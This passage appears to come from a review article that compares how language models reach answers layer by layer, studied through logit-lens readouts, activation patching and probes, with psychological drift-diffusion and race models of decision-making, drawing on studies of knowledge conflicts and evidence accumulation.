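The case is weaker for the other models. On QASC, a set of questions that require combining facts, the average rank of Llama's eventual answer improved from 2.35 to 1.42. This could happen if about 70 percent of those answers jumped to first place and the rest stayed where they were, or if the rank improved partially on every question. We can't tell which from the averages alone.

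The layer with the largest step also varied somewhat. In Llama, it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, the graduate-level dataset, where the model's final accuracy was only 0.32. It moved back to layer 18 after fine-tuning on similar questions. The step's location might be less reliable when the model has so little basis for choosing an answer.

The choice of labels affected how much accuracy rose at layer 25. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letters with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on QASC rose only from 0.27 to 0.57 at layer 25, then reached 0.77 by the last layer. With ordinary numbers, it rose from 0.31 to 0.73 at layer 25 and finished at 0.75. The questions had the same content, so part of what happens at and after layer 25 must concern the labels.

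### Choosing an answer and attaching a letter to it

To answer "B", a model has to work out which option is right and find its letter. The logit lens at the last position reads only the letter. If the model had already chosen Springfield but not yet matched it with B, the readout would still be near chance.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated the two steps in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from the residual stream at different points in the prompt. At the line break after the last option, the classifiers succeeded in the middle layers, before the model had reached the words "Answer: (". Near the end of the prompt, they succeeded only in later layers.

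Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but left the order of the options unchanged. At the line break, the classifiers could still identify the position of the correct option but no longer its letter. In late layers at the token just before the answer, they could still identify the letter but no longer the option's position. This suggests that the models first represent which option is right and attach the letter afterward.

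Patching complicates that account because the early signal, though readable, did not by itself control the answer. Wong and colleagues changed only the part of the residual stream that the classifiers used and measured how far the original letter's score recovered, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery. Changing the winner's identity had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the final token. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow changes may miss the form in which the network uses the information.

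A signal at the end of each option did affect the outcome. Transplanting the classifier's estimate of whether that option was correct, with options matched by letter, made the score recover by 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and by 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. Matching options by content had almost no effect or a negative one. The network thus seems to evaluate options one at a time as it reads them, somewhat like the separate inputs of a race model, and to combine these evaluations later.

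Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located the last step more precisely in Olmo, a 32-layer model. They ran the same question twice, with the correct option in a different place each time. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the other run. Replacing it at layer 24 or later changed the answer to the other letter, and this effect came from a single attention head.

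The logit lens did not show the letter clearly at that layer. The largest increases in the letter's score came from layers 26 and 29. Information can therefore determine the answer several layers before the lens shows it, which is another reason not to treat the layer where the answer becomes readable as the point where it is determined.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a different sequence when they replaced A, B, C and D with unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none appeared as a label in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the correct letter at layer 29. When the researchers transferred vectors from a prompt with letters to one with numbers, layer 29 was again decisive. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 its symbol.

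Feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all the letters together, which does not affect the margin. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 changed the margin by increasing the gap between the winner and the others.

Together, these experiments make it likely that a jump like Qwen's at layer 25 comes at least partly from the network matching a letter to an option it has already evaluated. The evidence is indirect because the studies used different models. A direct test would be to shuffle the letters in Qwen's questions and check whether the winning option's position was already fixed before layer 25.

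### Whether harder questions take more layers

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, but its answer could become readable at a later layer on harder questions, much as people respond more slowly when the evidence is weak. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories that required combining between 2 and 10 relationships. A simple one says that Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model had to continue with a single word such as "daughter", so it didn't have to match its answer to an option letter.

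In models of up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relationships became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

The delay in the larger models fits the diffusion model only partly. With a lower drift, evidence should start to build up at the same layer but grow more slowly. Curth and colleagues found a later start for hard stories, which is closer to the effect of a longer non-decision time. A later start makes sense if the network must combine one relationship before it can use the next, because the final answer has no support until most of the chain is complete. But accuracy measures the margin only indirectly, so a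 slow rise below the threshold for a correct answer could look like a late start.

They also used patching to find when information reached the last position. They replaced one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single token and layer. Information from the replaced word started moving to other tokens earlier in the network when the story was longer. Most models took in the story's last relationship last. This resembles evidence arriving at different times, but the order of the other relationships varied between models.

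After Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, answers became readable in earlier layers for easy stories and in later layers for hard ones. When they fine-tuned only the attention blocks, the models solved all the stories at similar depths. The fully fine-tuned models also lost their general ability to produce language and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Training can therefore produce a relationship between depth and difficulty that transformers do not always have.

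The last layers sometimes made the readout worse. In almost all the models, the probability of family words dropped near the end. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy on the longest stories at an intermediate layer but only 10 percent at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompt's format. By contrast, an accumulator that stopped at a threshold would have kept the earlier answer.

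### A diffusion equation for the path through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, described the movement of the residual stream with an equation that looks much like the diffusion model. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and passed them through a GPT-2 model with 24 layers. For each piece, they recorded the path of the last token's vector. The paths stayed close together, and a rotation and a stretch predicted their average movement from one layer to a later one:

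vector at the later layer = stretched and rotated earlier vector + random remainder

The remainder averaged zero and was close to normally distributed. Simulations based on this equation closely reproduced how the vectors spread out between layers 12 and 16. A network with random weights did not follow the equation, so the pattern results from training. It also appeared in newer models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2, except at their last layer.

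Sarfati and colleagues use the remainder to represent what someone can't predict from the last token's vector without seeing the rest of the text. It is not noise in the usual sense, because the forward pass is deterministic.

The size of the noise in the fitted equation also changes differently from noise in the diffusion model. Its variance grows by about 20 percent per layer, making it roughly 63 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 1. This variance depends on which layer is being predicted, but not on how many layers ahead that is. In a standard diffusion process, predicting eight steps ahead involves eight times as much variance as predicting one. The average movement in the fitted equation also depends on the current vector, unlike the drift in the diffusion model.

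More importantly, the equation describes the whole vector, not the margin between two answers. Sarfati and colleagues note that deviations from the average path are essential for predicting the next token, so the information that separates Springfield from Chicago would lie largely in the part that the equation treats as random. A good fit shows that a diffusion equation can summarize many paths, but not how the network chooses between two answers.

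### Telling steady drift from a late switch

Patching could distinguish the two more clearly than the logit lens. Suppose one prompt leads to Springfield with a final margin of 3.2 and another leads to Chicago by the same amount. In a 32-layer model with steady drift, each layer contributes 0.1 toward the winner. If researchers replace the last position's vector after layer 8 with the one from the Chicago prompt, it brings a margin of −0.8, and the remaining 24 layers add 2.4. The final margin is 1.6. With a switch at layer 24, replacing the vector has no effect before that layer and reverses the answer completely from then on:

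| Final margin after replacing the vector at | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Switch at layer 24 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

The calculation assumes that later layers contribute the same amount regardless of the vector they receive. Researchers would also need to look at the margin between answers, because the preferred answer changes only once whether or not it builds up gradually.

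Wiegreffe and colleagues' results for Olmo are close to the second row, with only small effects at layers 22 and 23 on one dataset. However, they concern letters and cover only the last position. Evidence might build up gradually at the options and reach the last position in a single step, which would look the same as a switch at that position.

The shapes that researchers have seen or might see with the logit lens are therefore compatible with more than one process:

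| Path of the margin across layers | Simplest explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Similar increases at every layer | Steady drift | A finished choice that gradually becomes readable |
| Near zero, then a jump at the same layer on most questions | Late switch | An earlier choice that the network translates or matches to a letter |
| Favors the rival at first, then rises steadily | Head start for the rival, then steady drift | Early readouts that favor common words |
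| Moves toward the rival, then back | Drift that changes direction | Two separate processes, such as a quick association and a slower retrieval |

Steady drift has the least support. The gradual convergence in GPT-2 is consistent with it, but nostalgebraist examined top predictions, ranks and whole probability distributions, not the margin between two competing answers. The jump in Qwen and the change of labels in Olmo fit a late switch much better. OLMo-2's path on capitals requires either a head start for the famous city or a drift that changes direction. The lens is poorly suited to distinguishing these two explanations because its early readouts are the least reliable.

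## How stored and contextual answers interfere inside the network

Psychologists told race models apart partly by response times, which a language model does not have. But researchers can intervene inside the network, for example by strengthening or removing the support for Chicago. Springfield's support should then stay the same if the two answers race independently, and change if there is inhibition between them. A third possibility is that both answers depend on one shared signal, such as a switch between memory and prompt.

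Softmax complicates this test because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A fall in Springfield's logit is therefore weak evidence of inhibition by itself. Suppose a passage raises Chicago's logit from 10 to 15 and lowers the logits of Springfield and every other city by 1. Springfield has lost nothing relative to the cities that the passage doesn't mention, so the passage has only promoted Chicago. If only Springfield's logit had fallen, the passage would have inhibited Springfield.

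### Late attention heads that lower the copied answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The copied answer (here, Google) scored higher than the stored answer (Apple) in 96 percent of cases. Measured with the logit lens, both answers' scores rose steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than feed-forward blocks did.

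Several heads in the second half of the network copied "Google" from the first sentence. Two heads in the last two layers had the opposite effect and supplied about 70 percent of all the heads' support for the stored answer, "Apple". They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the word "iPhone". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied this attention by five, the share of cases in which the stored answer won rose from 4 to 50 percent. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, raised that share from 30 to 50 percent.

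The stored answer also won more often when the two answers were similar words. This may be because similar words have similar output vectors. If a head copies Google from the context and raises its logit by 2, Apple's logit might rise by 1 because its vector points partly in the same direction. Copying would then add only 1 to Google's margin over Apple, and the two scores would not be independent even if no part of the network compared the answers.

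Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work in 2025. The original study had meant to include only prompts for which GPT-2's top prediction, without the false sentence, was the true answer. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met this condition. After correcting this, they still found that a few attention heads in late layers of GPT-2 and Pythia favored the stored answer by suppressing the copied one.

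The researchers could not find equally specialized heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favored copying, or boosting two that favored the stored answer, raised the stored answer's share only from 15 to 22 percent. Llama may spread this function over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

The wording of the prompt affected GPT-2's answers as much as the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", the model gave the stored answer 50 percent of the time without any change to its heads. The original prompts encourage word-for-word repetition, so they probably exaggerate how strongly a false statement competes with memory.

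### Suppression of true statements as well as false ones

The two heads might suppress "Google" because it is false, or they might suppress copying whether the statement is true or not. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the false answer in each prompt with the true one. If the heads targeted falsehoods, boosting them should have had little effect on how often the models gave the true answer. But stronger boosts made the models give it less often, and with a tenfold boost, both GPT-2 and Pythia gave it less than 70 percent of the time. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general.

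Campregher and colleagues also noticed that in 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With a tenfold boost, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71 percent of these prompts but on only 23 percent of the others. On the prompts without this hint, it gave neither answer 45 percent of the time.

We would expect this if the heads lower one answer's score without raising the other's. Suppose Chicago scores 15, Peoria 13.5 and Springfield 13. Lowering Chicago's score by 3 makes Peoria the winner. A model that tracks only the margin between Springfield and Chicago could not represent this result, because any evidence against Chicago would favor Springfield.

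The results also show that the heads lower the true answer's score even when the prompt states that answer, so memory and prompt agree. This differs from inhibition in race models, which lowers an answer's score because its rival has support. The closest counterpart in an accumulator model is leak, in which an answer's total falls regardless of its rivals. An independent race could therefore include this suppression.

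### Heads that support both answers

Earlier research divided influential attention heads into memory heads, which promote the stored answer, and context heads, which promote the context answer. This division would suit a race model because each accumulator would have its own inputs. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the division doesn't hold when the strength of the conflict changes. They asked Gemma, a small Google model, to name capitals when the prompt contained no conflicting text, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. They then switched off parts of the network and measured how the answers' probabilities changed.

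Without a conflict, removing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward block made the stored answer less likely, whereas after the persuasive paragraph, removing almost any block made it more likely. After a single false sentence, some removals made the stored answer more likely and others made it less likely. A block's contribution therefore depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream.

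Two of the four most influential memory heads in the single-sentence prompts acted as context heads when the prompt contained a paragraph. Switching off one of these two heads made the context answer 13 percentage points more likely after a single sentence but 17 points less likely after a paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry stored and contextual information together.

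The heads' effects were also not additive. After the persuasive paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each one alone had helped. Removing one head probably changed what later heads did. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They record the chosen heads' outputs in the first run and add scaled copies of them in the second, so that the size of each correction does not depend on the others.

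Springfield and Chicago could still have separate totals despite these results, because one head can add to both. But the results make it hard to equate either answer's drift with the output of a fixed set of heads. A race model fitted to prompts with one false sentence might wrongly predict the effect of removing a head when the prompt contains a paragraph instead.

### Context answers that lead and then lose

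In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) looked for cases in which the context answer ranks first at some layer but is not the final answer. They took 500 questions with knowledge conflicts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and used the logit lens to rank the context answer, which was also the correct one, at every layer. They found 282 such cases. The context answer lost its lead before the last layer in 154 of them and at the last layer in 128.

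Ma and colleagues attribute this to late feed-forward blocks that restore the stored answer, but some of the reversals may have other causes. Their main example asks how many episodes are in season 5 of a television series. The network favors 111 in its middle layers but finally answers 5, which it could have copied from the question. Formatting may also explain some of the 128 last-layer reversals, since Curth and colleagues found that the last layers sometimes replace a good answer with a blank line.

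Ma and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the part of each feed-forward output that lowered the score of a word the passage seemed to support. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages altered to contradict stored answers, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 61 to 79 percent. But an older method that adjusts only the final scores reached 80 percent, so the improvement doesn't show that late feed-forward blocks caused the errors.

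An answer can lose its lead without being inhibited by its rival. Suppose the two answers don't affect each other, and Chicago gains 1 unit of support per layer for ten layers and then nothing, while Springfield gains 0.6 per layer for twenty. Chicago leads by 4 at layer 10 and trails by 2 at layer 20. Strong inhibition between the totals would make such reversals rarer, because the leading answer would hold its rival back. Ma and colleagues tracked ranks, which cannot show whether the context answer lost support or the stored answer gained it.

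### Outdated facts and signals that select a source

In *CoRect*, the two answers come from different sources, but a model can also store two competing answers. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using former and more recent holders of positions such as chief executive or head of state. They selected cases in which four models preferred the earlier holder when asked a plain question but the later one when the question began with a phrase such as "As of 2024".

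They then transferred the vector at the last position from the dated prompt into the plain one, one layer at a time. In early layers, this changed the answer in only 1 to 9 percent of cases. At the most effective layer, it did so in 72 to 85 percent:

| Model | Number of layers | Highest share of answers changed | Layers close to that peak (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 72% | 22–27 |
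| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 85% | 22–27 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 82% | 18–31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 82% | 23–31 |

The high rates near the end are partly unavoidable. After the last layer, the vector at the last position fully determines the next token, so transferring it also transfers the prediction. The small effect of early transfers is more informative, because it suggests that information about the date reached the last position only in the middle or upper layers. The date could have influenced the answer gradually after that, since the share of changed answers shows when the margin crosses zero but not how quickly it moves.

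A second experiment points to a shared signal. Hossain and colleagues averaged the change that the date caused in the vector and added the average to the plain prompts. Adding it changed between 29 and 62 percent of the answers, while adding a random change of the same size changed 18 to 31 percent. The difference was small in Mistral, at 29 versus 24 percent.

The average comes from many questions with different names as answers, so it is unlikely to work by promoting particular names. It more likely causes later layers to give the recent fact more weight. Adding it near the beginning of the network worked at least as well in new cases as adding it at the layer where transfers had the most effect, which fits this explanation.

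A similar signal may affect the choice between memory and prompt. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that adding a vector can shift a model between copying from the prompt and recalling from memory, and that copying is easier to induce. In accumulator terms, such a signal sets the drifts of both answers but isn't evidence for either.

### How much support a piece of evidence needs

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured how much the positions containing a piece of evidence contribute to the choice of a token. They compared prompts that differed only in what the evidence stated. For each layer, they recorded how this difference changed the vectors that attention brought from those positions, and how sensitive the answer's score was to such a change. To a first approximation,

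change in the answer's log-probability = sum over layers of (sensitivity · change in the vector from the evidence)

where the dot is a dot product, so a change in an unhelpful direction counts against the answer. Terms of 0.8, 0.6 and −1.2 would add up to only 0.2. The evidence changed the vectors more in later layers, while the score was more sensitive to changes in earlier ones. The product therefore peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

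Chen and colleagues then weakened the contribution from the evidence in cases where the model had stated a fact correctly. The table shows the median margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor:

| Share of the contribution removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
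| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | −4.6 | −9.3 |

Removing the whole contribution of the evidence in the prompt changed the chosen token in 44 to 88 percent of cases, compared with at most 4 percent for other parts of the prompt. The evidence is therefore responsible for many of these choices.

However, the margin doesn't fall in a straight line. If the evidence supplied a fixed drift, each quarter removed should lower the margin by the same amount, but in Llama the first quarter lowers it by 0.2 and the third by 6.6. Part of the difference could come from a change in which competitor is strongest. Later layers may also compensate for small losses but not for large ones.

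Strengthening the evidence sometimes corrected a wrong choice. In cases where the token supported by the evidence trailed by a median of 3, adding the evidence's contribution again at twice its size made that token win 44 percent of the time. In real hallucinations from an existing collection, the median deficit was 5.4, and adding four times the contribution corrected 33 percent of them, compared with 5 percent for a random vector of the same size. When models had failed to follow a rule in the prompt, the deficits were typically above 11, and adding 16 times the contribution of the rule's text corrected none of the failures.

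This resembles a head start that new evidence has to overcome. But strengthening the evidence did not keep increasing its influence. In the group with the median deficit of 3, Chen and colleagues corrected slightly fewer choices when they multiplied the evidence's contribution by 16 than when they doubled it. In a simple accumulator, the larger increase would have corrected more choices.

### Race conditions

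A passage can also fail because the network interprets it too late. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, call this a race condition, a computing term for an error caused by parallel operations finishing in the wrong order. In their example, John is going fishing and walks to the bank, and the question is whether he can make an ATM transaction there. The network has to use "fishing" to interpret "bank" as a riverbank before the question's tokens read the vector for "bank". Otherwise, it may answer yes.

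One of the three sets of questions concerns overrides. In one prompt, Gemma-2-9b is told that Egypt has just renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut. It is then asked in separate questions whether the capital is named Beirut and whether it is named Cairo, and it had to answer both correctly. Inserting up to five irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia sharply reduced its accuracy.

Lepori and colleagues then blocked attention to the announcement five layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the network reduced accuracy, but blocking it after about layer 20 had almost no effect. From about the same layer on, the logit lens could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After this point, further changes in how the network represents "Egypt" seem to have little effect on the question's tokens.

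To test whether timing caused the errors, the researchers copied the subject word's vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, which corrected many answers. The improvement was similar when they held the vector fixed until it reached its original layer, so extra processing of the word can't explain it. They counted a pair of questions as corrected if any combination of layers worked, which makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice. But random changes helped far less, even though they were also tried many times.

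In a race condition, one step of processing needs the result of another but doesn't wait for it. Unlike a race between accumulators, this doesn't require a rival answer or a threshold.

A race condition can still affect an accumulator by delaying its evidence. Suppose Springfield leads by 3. Once the network has connected "Illinois" with the passage, each layer up to layer 20 moves the margin by 0.4 toward Chicago. If the connection is complete by layer 8, the margin moves by 4.8 and Chicago wins. If irrelevant sentences delay the connection until layer 16, the margin moves by only 1.6 and Springfield wins. The delay would look like weak evidence from the passage to researchers who saw only the answers. They could tell the two apart by moving the interpreted vector to an earlier layer, as Lepori and colleagues did.

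### When the passage suppresses recall

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, link timing to inhibition. They gave models a written statement that contradicted a known fact about a celebrity, building or artwork, then identified the subject either by name or with a picture. Most of the models gave the stored answer more often when the subject was pictured. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, gave the stored artist for 4 percent of named artworks but 52 percent of pictured ones. Gemma-3-27B showed little difference overall.

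To explain this, the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For named subjects, this moved the margin strongly toward the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the test with the feed-forward outputs at those tokens fixed at their values from a run with normal attention. The false statement therefore acts largely by changing the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens.

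For named subjects, removing those blocks had relatively little effect, which suggests that they were failing to recall the stored answer. If they had instead been promoting the context answer, removing them should have favored the stored one. For pictured subjects, removing them moved the margin toward the context answer, as it should if they were still recalling the stored one. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the false statement normally suppresses recall early in the network, but that the network recognizes pictures too late for this to happen.

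Recall can weaken even when the prompt contains no rival answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which six models disregarded the trained answer in over 60 percent of cases when text was added to the prompt, whether or not the text was relevant. An irrelevant passage provides no evidence for Chicago, so inhibition between Springfield and Chicago can't explain this. Adding any passage may make the network rely less on memory in general.

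### What an independent race can and cannot produce

The table compares an independent race with a race that includes inhibition. Both are stopped by a deadline, and in both an answer can lose evidence as well as gain it:

| Finding | Independent race | Race with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Late heads lower the copied answer, even when it is true | Can produce it, through leak or negative evidence | Inhibition does not explain it, because there is no rival |
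| The context answer leads in middle layers and then loses | Can produce it, if the stored answer gains more later | Can produce it, but strong inhibition between totals makes it less likely |
| The false statement suppresses recall of the stored answer | Cannot produce it | Can produce it, if evidence for one answer reduces the other's input |
| Recall suppression fails when the network recognizes the subject late | Cannot produce it, because it has no such suppression | Can produce it, if the inhibition arrives late |
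| A head changes sides when the conflict gets stronger | Cannot produce it with fixed inputs | Cannot produce it with fixed inputs |

The suppression of recall that Paraselli and colleagues found is therefore the best evidence against an independent race. The passage seems to inhibit the input to the stored answer, since it interferes with recall at the subject's tokens, before the result reaches the final position. This is closer to competing inputs than to the leaky competing accumulator, in which one answer's accumulated total inhibits the other's. None of these experiments shows that a stronger lead for Chicago by itself reduces Springfield's score.

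A more direct test would vary the strength of the passage and measure Springfield's logit relative to cities that the passage doesn't mention. Inhibition might be the smaller effect, since Kawada and Kellis found that promoting the proposed answer outweighs suppressing the true one.

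## How evidence adds up over the prompt and in written reasoning

A prompt can present evidence in many small pieces, such as a series of test results or examples. The prompt then resembles the changing displays in psychologists' experiments, and researchers can measure how much each piece affects the answer. In an accumulator without leak, equally strong pieces have the same influence wherever they appear.

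### Counting letters one turn at a time

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested this with seven models. They named two target letters, showed a sequence one letter per turn and asked which target had appeared more often. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Other versions changed the length or the size of the majority, or added irrelevant letters. They inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter except the last, so each model saw the whole sequence. The model then answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

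A single running total solves the task: add 1 for each A, subtract 1 for each B and look at the sign at the end. To find out how the models weighted the letters, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the final margin between the two answers:

margin of A over B = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error

Here xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i was an A, −1 if it was a B and 0 if it was neither. The weight wᵢ estimates how much a letter at that position moved the margin. The running total gives every position the same weight.

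Direct answers depended disproportionately on the last few letters. The first letter had slightly more weight than those after it, and letters in the middle had very little. Uneven weights can reverse an answer. In the sequence AAABB, A wins by one if every letter counts equally. If each letter counts only 80 percent as much as the next one, the three As add up to 1.56 and the two Bs to 1.80, so B wins. After written reasoning, the weights were nearly equal, and the models gave the correct letter more probability than when they answered directly, at every sequence length and every size of majority.

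In the AAABB example, a leak of 0.2 would produce the uneven weights. But Xue and colleagues warn that their weights describe the models' behavior and are not estimates of an internal accumulator. A model with no leak would produce the same weights if it counted later letters more heavily as they arrived. A model with no running total could also produce them if it drew on the letters directly when it answered and relied mostly on recent ones.

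The researchers therefore also recorded attention in four of the models. Among the letters, the position that produces the answer attended mostly to the first and last ones, with and without written reasoning. The even weights therefore can't have come from attending more evenly to the letters at that position. In the reasoning texts that the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, and the answer position attended partly to those counts. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens in general as a stored state that lets a process continue from one forward pass to the next.

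Xue and colleagues conclude that the model probably builds the count as it reasons, rather than reading out one it had already formed. They did not alter the written counts to see whether the answer changed to match, or check whether the residual stream already held a running count before the reasoning began. The models were also fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger ones might count better without reasoning.

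Practice did not help in a second experiment, in which the models played ten 20-letter games in one conversation and learned after each game only whether they had been right. They answered directly and could do so before the last letter. Over the ten games, they became more confident but gave the correct letter less probability and the last letter more weight.

The performance measure was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter, which penalizes confident errors heavily. A model that is right 55 percent of the time scores 0.69 if it always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.6, but a worse 1.09 if it always gives it 0.9. Some of the decline could therefore reflect growing confidence rather than more wrong answers. The greater reliance on the last letter is clearer evidence that feedback failed to teach the models to count.

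### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players choose their own evidence. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each color half the time. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Forty-six people completed 100 games each. The researchers also tested 28 models, from Gemma 2B to GPT-5, and ran eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort.

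A red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds. In one 15-round game, button A gave three reds and one green, C gave five reds and two greens, and B and D each gave one red and one green. Multiplying the factors gives 1.17 for A, 0.76 for C and 0.36 each for B and D. A is therefore the best answer, with a probability of 0.44.

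A player can fail by collecting uninformative results or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good ones. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have been right if they had drawn the best conclusion from their results. The sampling loss is how far this rate falls below the optimal player's success rate, and the inference loss is how far the player's actual success rate falls below this rate.

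The optimal player is right 67.8 percent of the time. People were right about 61 percent of the time, losing 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. At high effort, the eight models lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling but only 2.9 through inference. Raising effort from low to high reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points and their sampling loss by 3.0.

Models also gained much more from extra evidence when they could reason. Between games of 2 rounds and games of 15, success rose by an average of 40 points for models at high reasoning effort and by about 3 for models that could output only a single token. The optimal player's success rose by 42 points.

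Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of the players' choices in which a memory parameter, β, sets how much each round's evidence counts at the end. If β is positive, evidence loses a fixed proportion of its weight every round, as it does with leak. If β is negative, early evidence dominates. These are the weights in a 15-round game:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
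| β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| β = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β = −0.2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The most successful players had a memory parameter near zero, and high effort usually moved this parameter closer to zero. A second parameter measures how consistently the final choice follows the retained evidence, and it alone accounted for 63 percent of the variation in inference loss between models. Some models may therefore retain the evidence reasonably well but make little use of it. The memory parameter is hard to estimate for models that choose almost at random.

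The fitted β of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was negative at low effort and near zero at high effort. In the game described above, the model's reasoning at low effort mentioned only that C had been red twice, and it answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results and answered A. It chose A because three out of four is a larger share of reds than five out of seven, not because it had combined the odds. A model following this rule would choose a button that was red on its only press over one that was red on nine presses out of ten, although the second is 22 times as likely to be biased. Nearly equal weights therefore don't show that a model adds up evidence as the sequential probability ratio test does.

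Guiomar and colleagues also looked for the fitted quantities inside gpt-oss-20b. They averaged the residual stream over the last five reasoning tokens of each round and trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict the model's choice. The probes explained more than 80 percent of the variation at both effort levels. But probes trained at one level failed almost completely at the other, so the model represented its choices differently at the two levels.

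The researchers then followed one game in which the best answer changed from C to A around round 11. At high effort, the internal state moved away from the region associated with C in round 12 and settled near A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near C throughout. This matches the fitted memory, but it is only one game and the evidence is correlational. A simpler explanation is that the probes may have partly detected a letter the model had just written, since reasoning often ends by stating the chosen letter and the probes worked best in early-to-middle layers.

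### Whether two pieces of evidence add up

Direct answers in the letter task favored late evidence, while gpt-oss-20b at low effort favored early evidence. The difference could come from the models, the format or the fact that button players choose what to observe. In any case, it isn't safe to apply a leak estimated in one task to another.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of evidence order with more realistic material. Models read a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line. They then saw up to 16 related experimental results and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The change in log-odds after each result measures that result's effect.

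When the researchers reordered the same results, earlier ones tended to count more. Written reasoning reduced this bias, but the reduction changed the odds by only about 12 percent. The researchers also presented a supporting and a refuting result separately and together. In an accumulator with fixed inputs, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the joint effect differed from that sum by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities reduced the difference to a factor of less than 1.3, so the architecture does not make the failure to add unavoidable.

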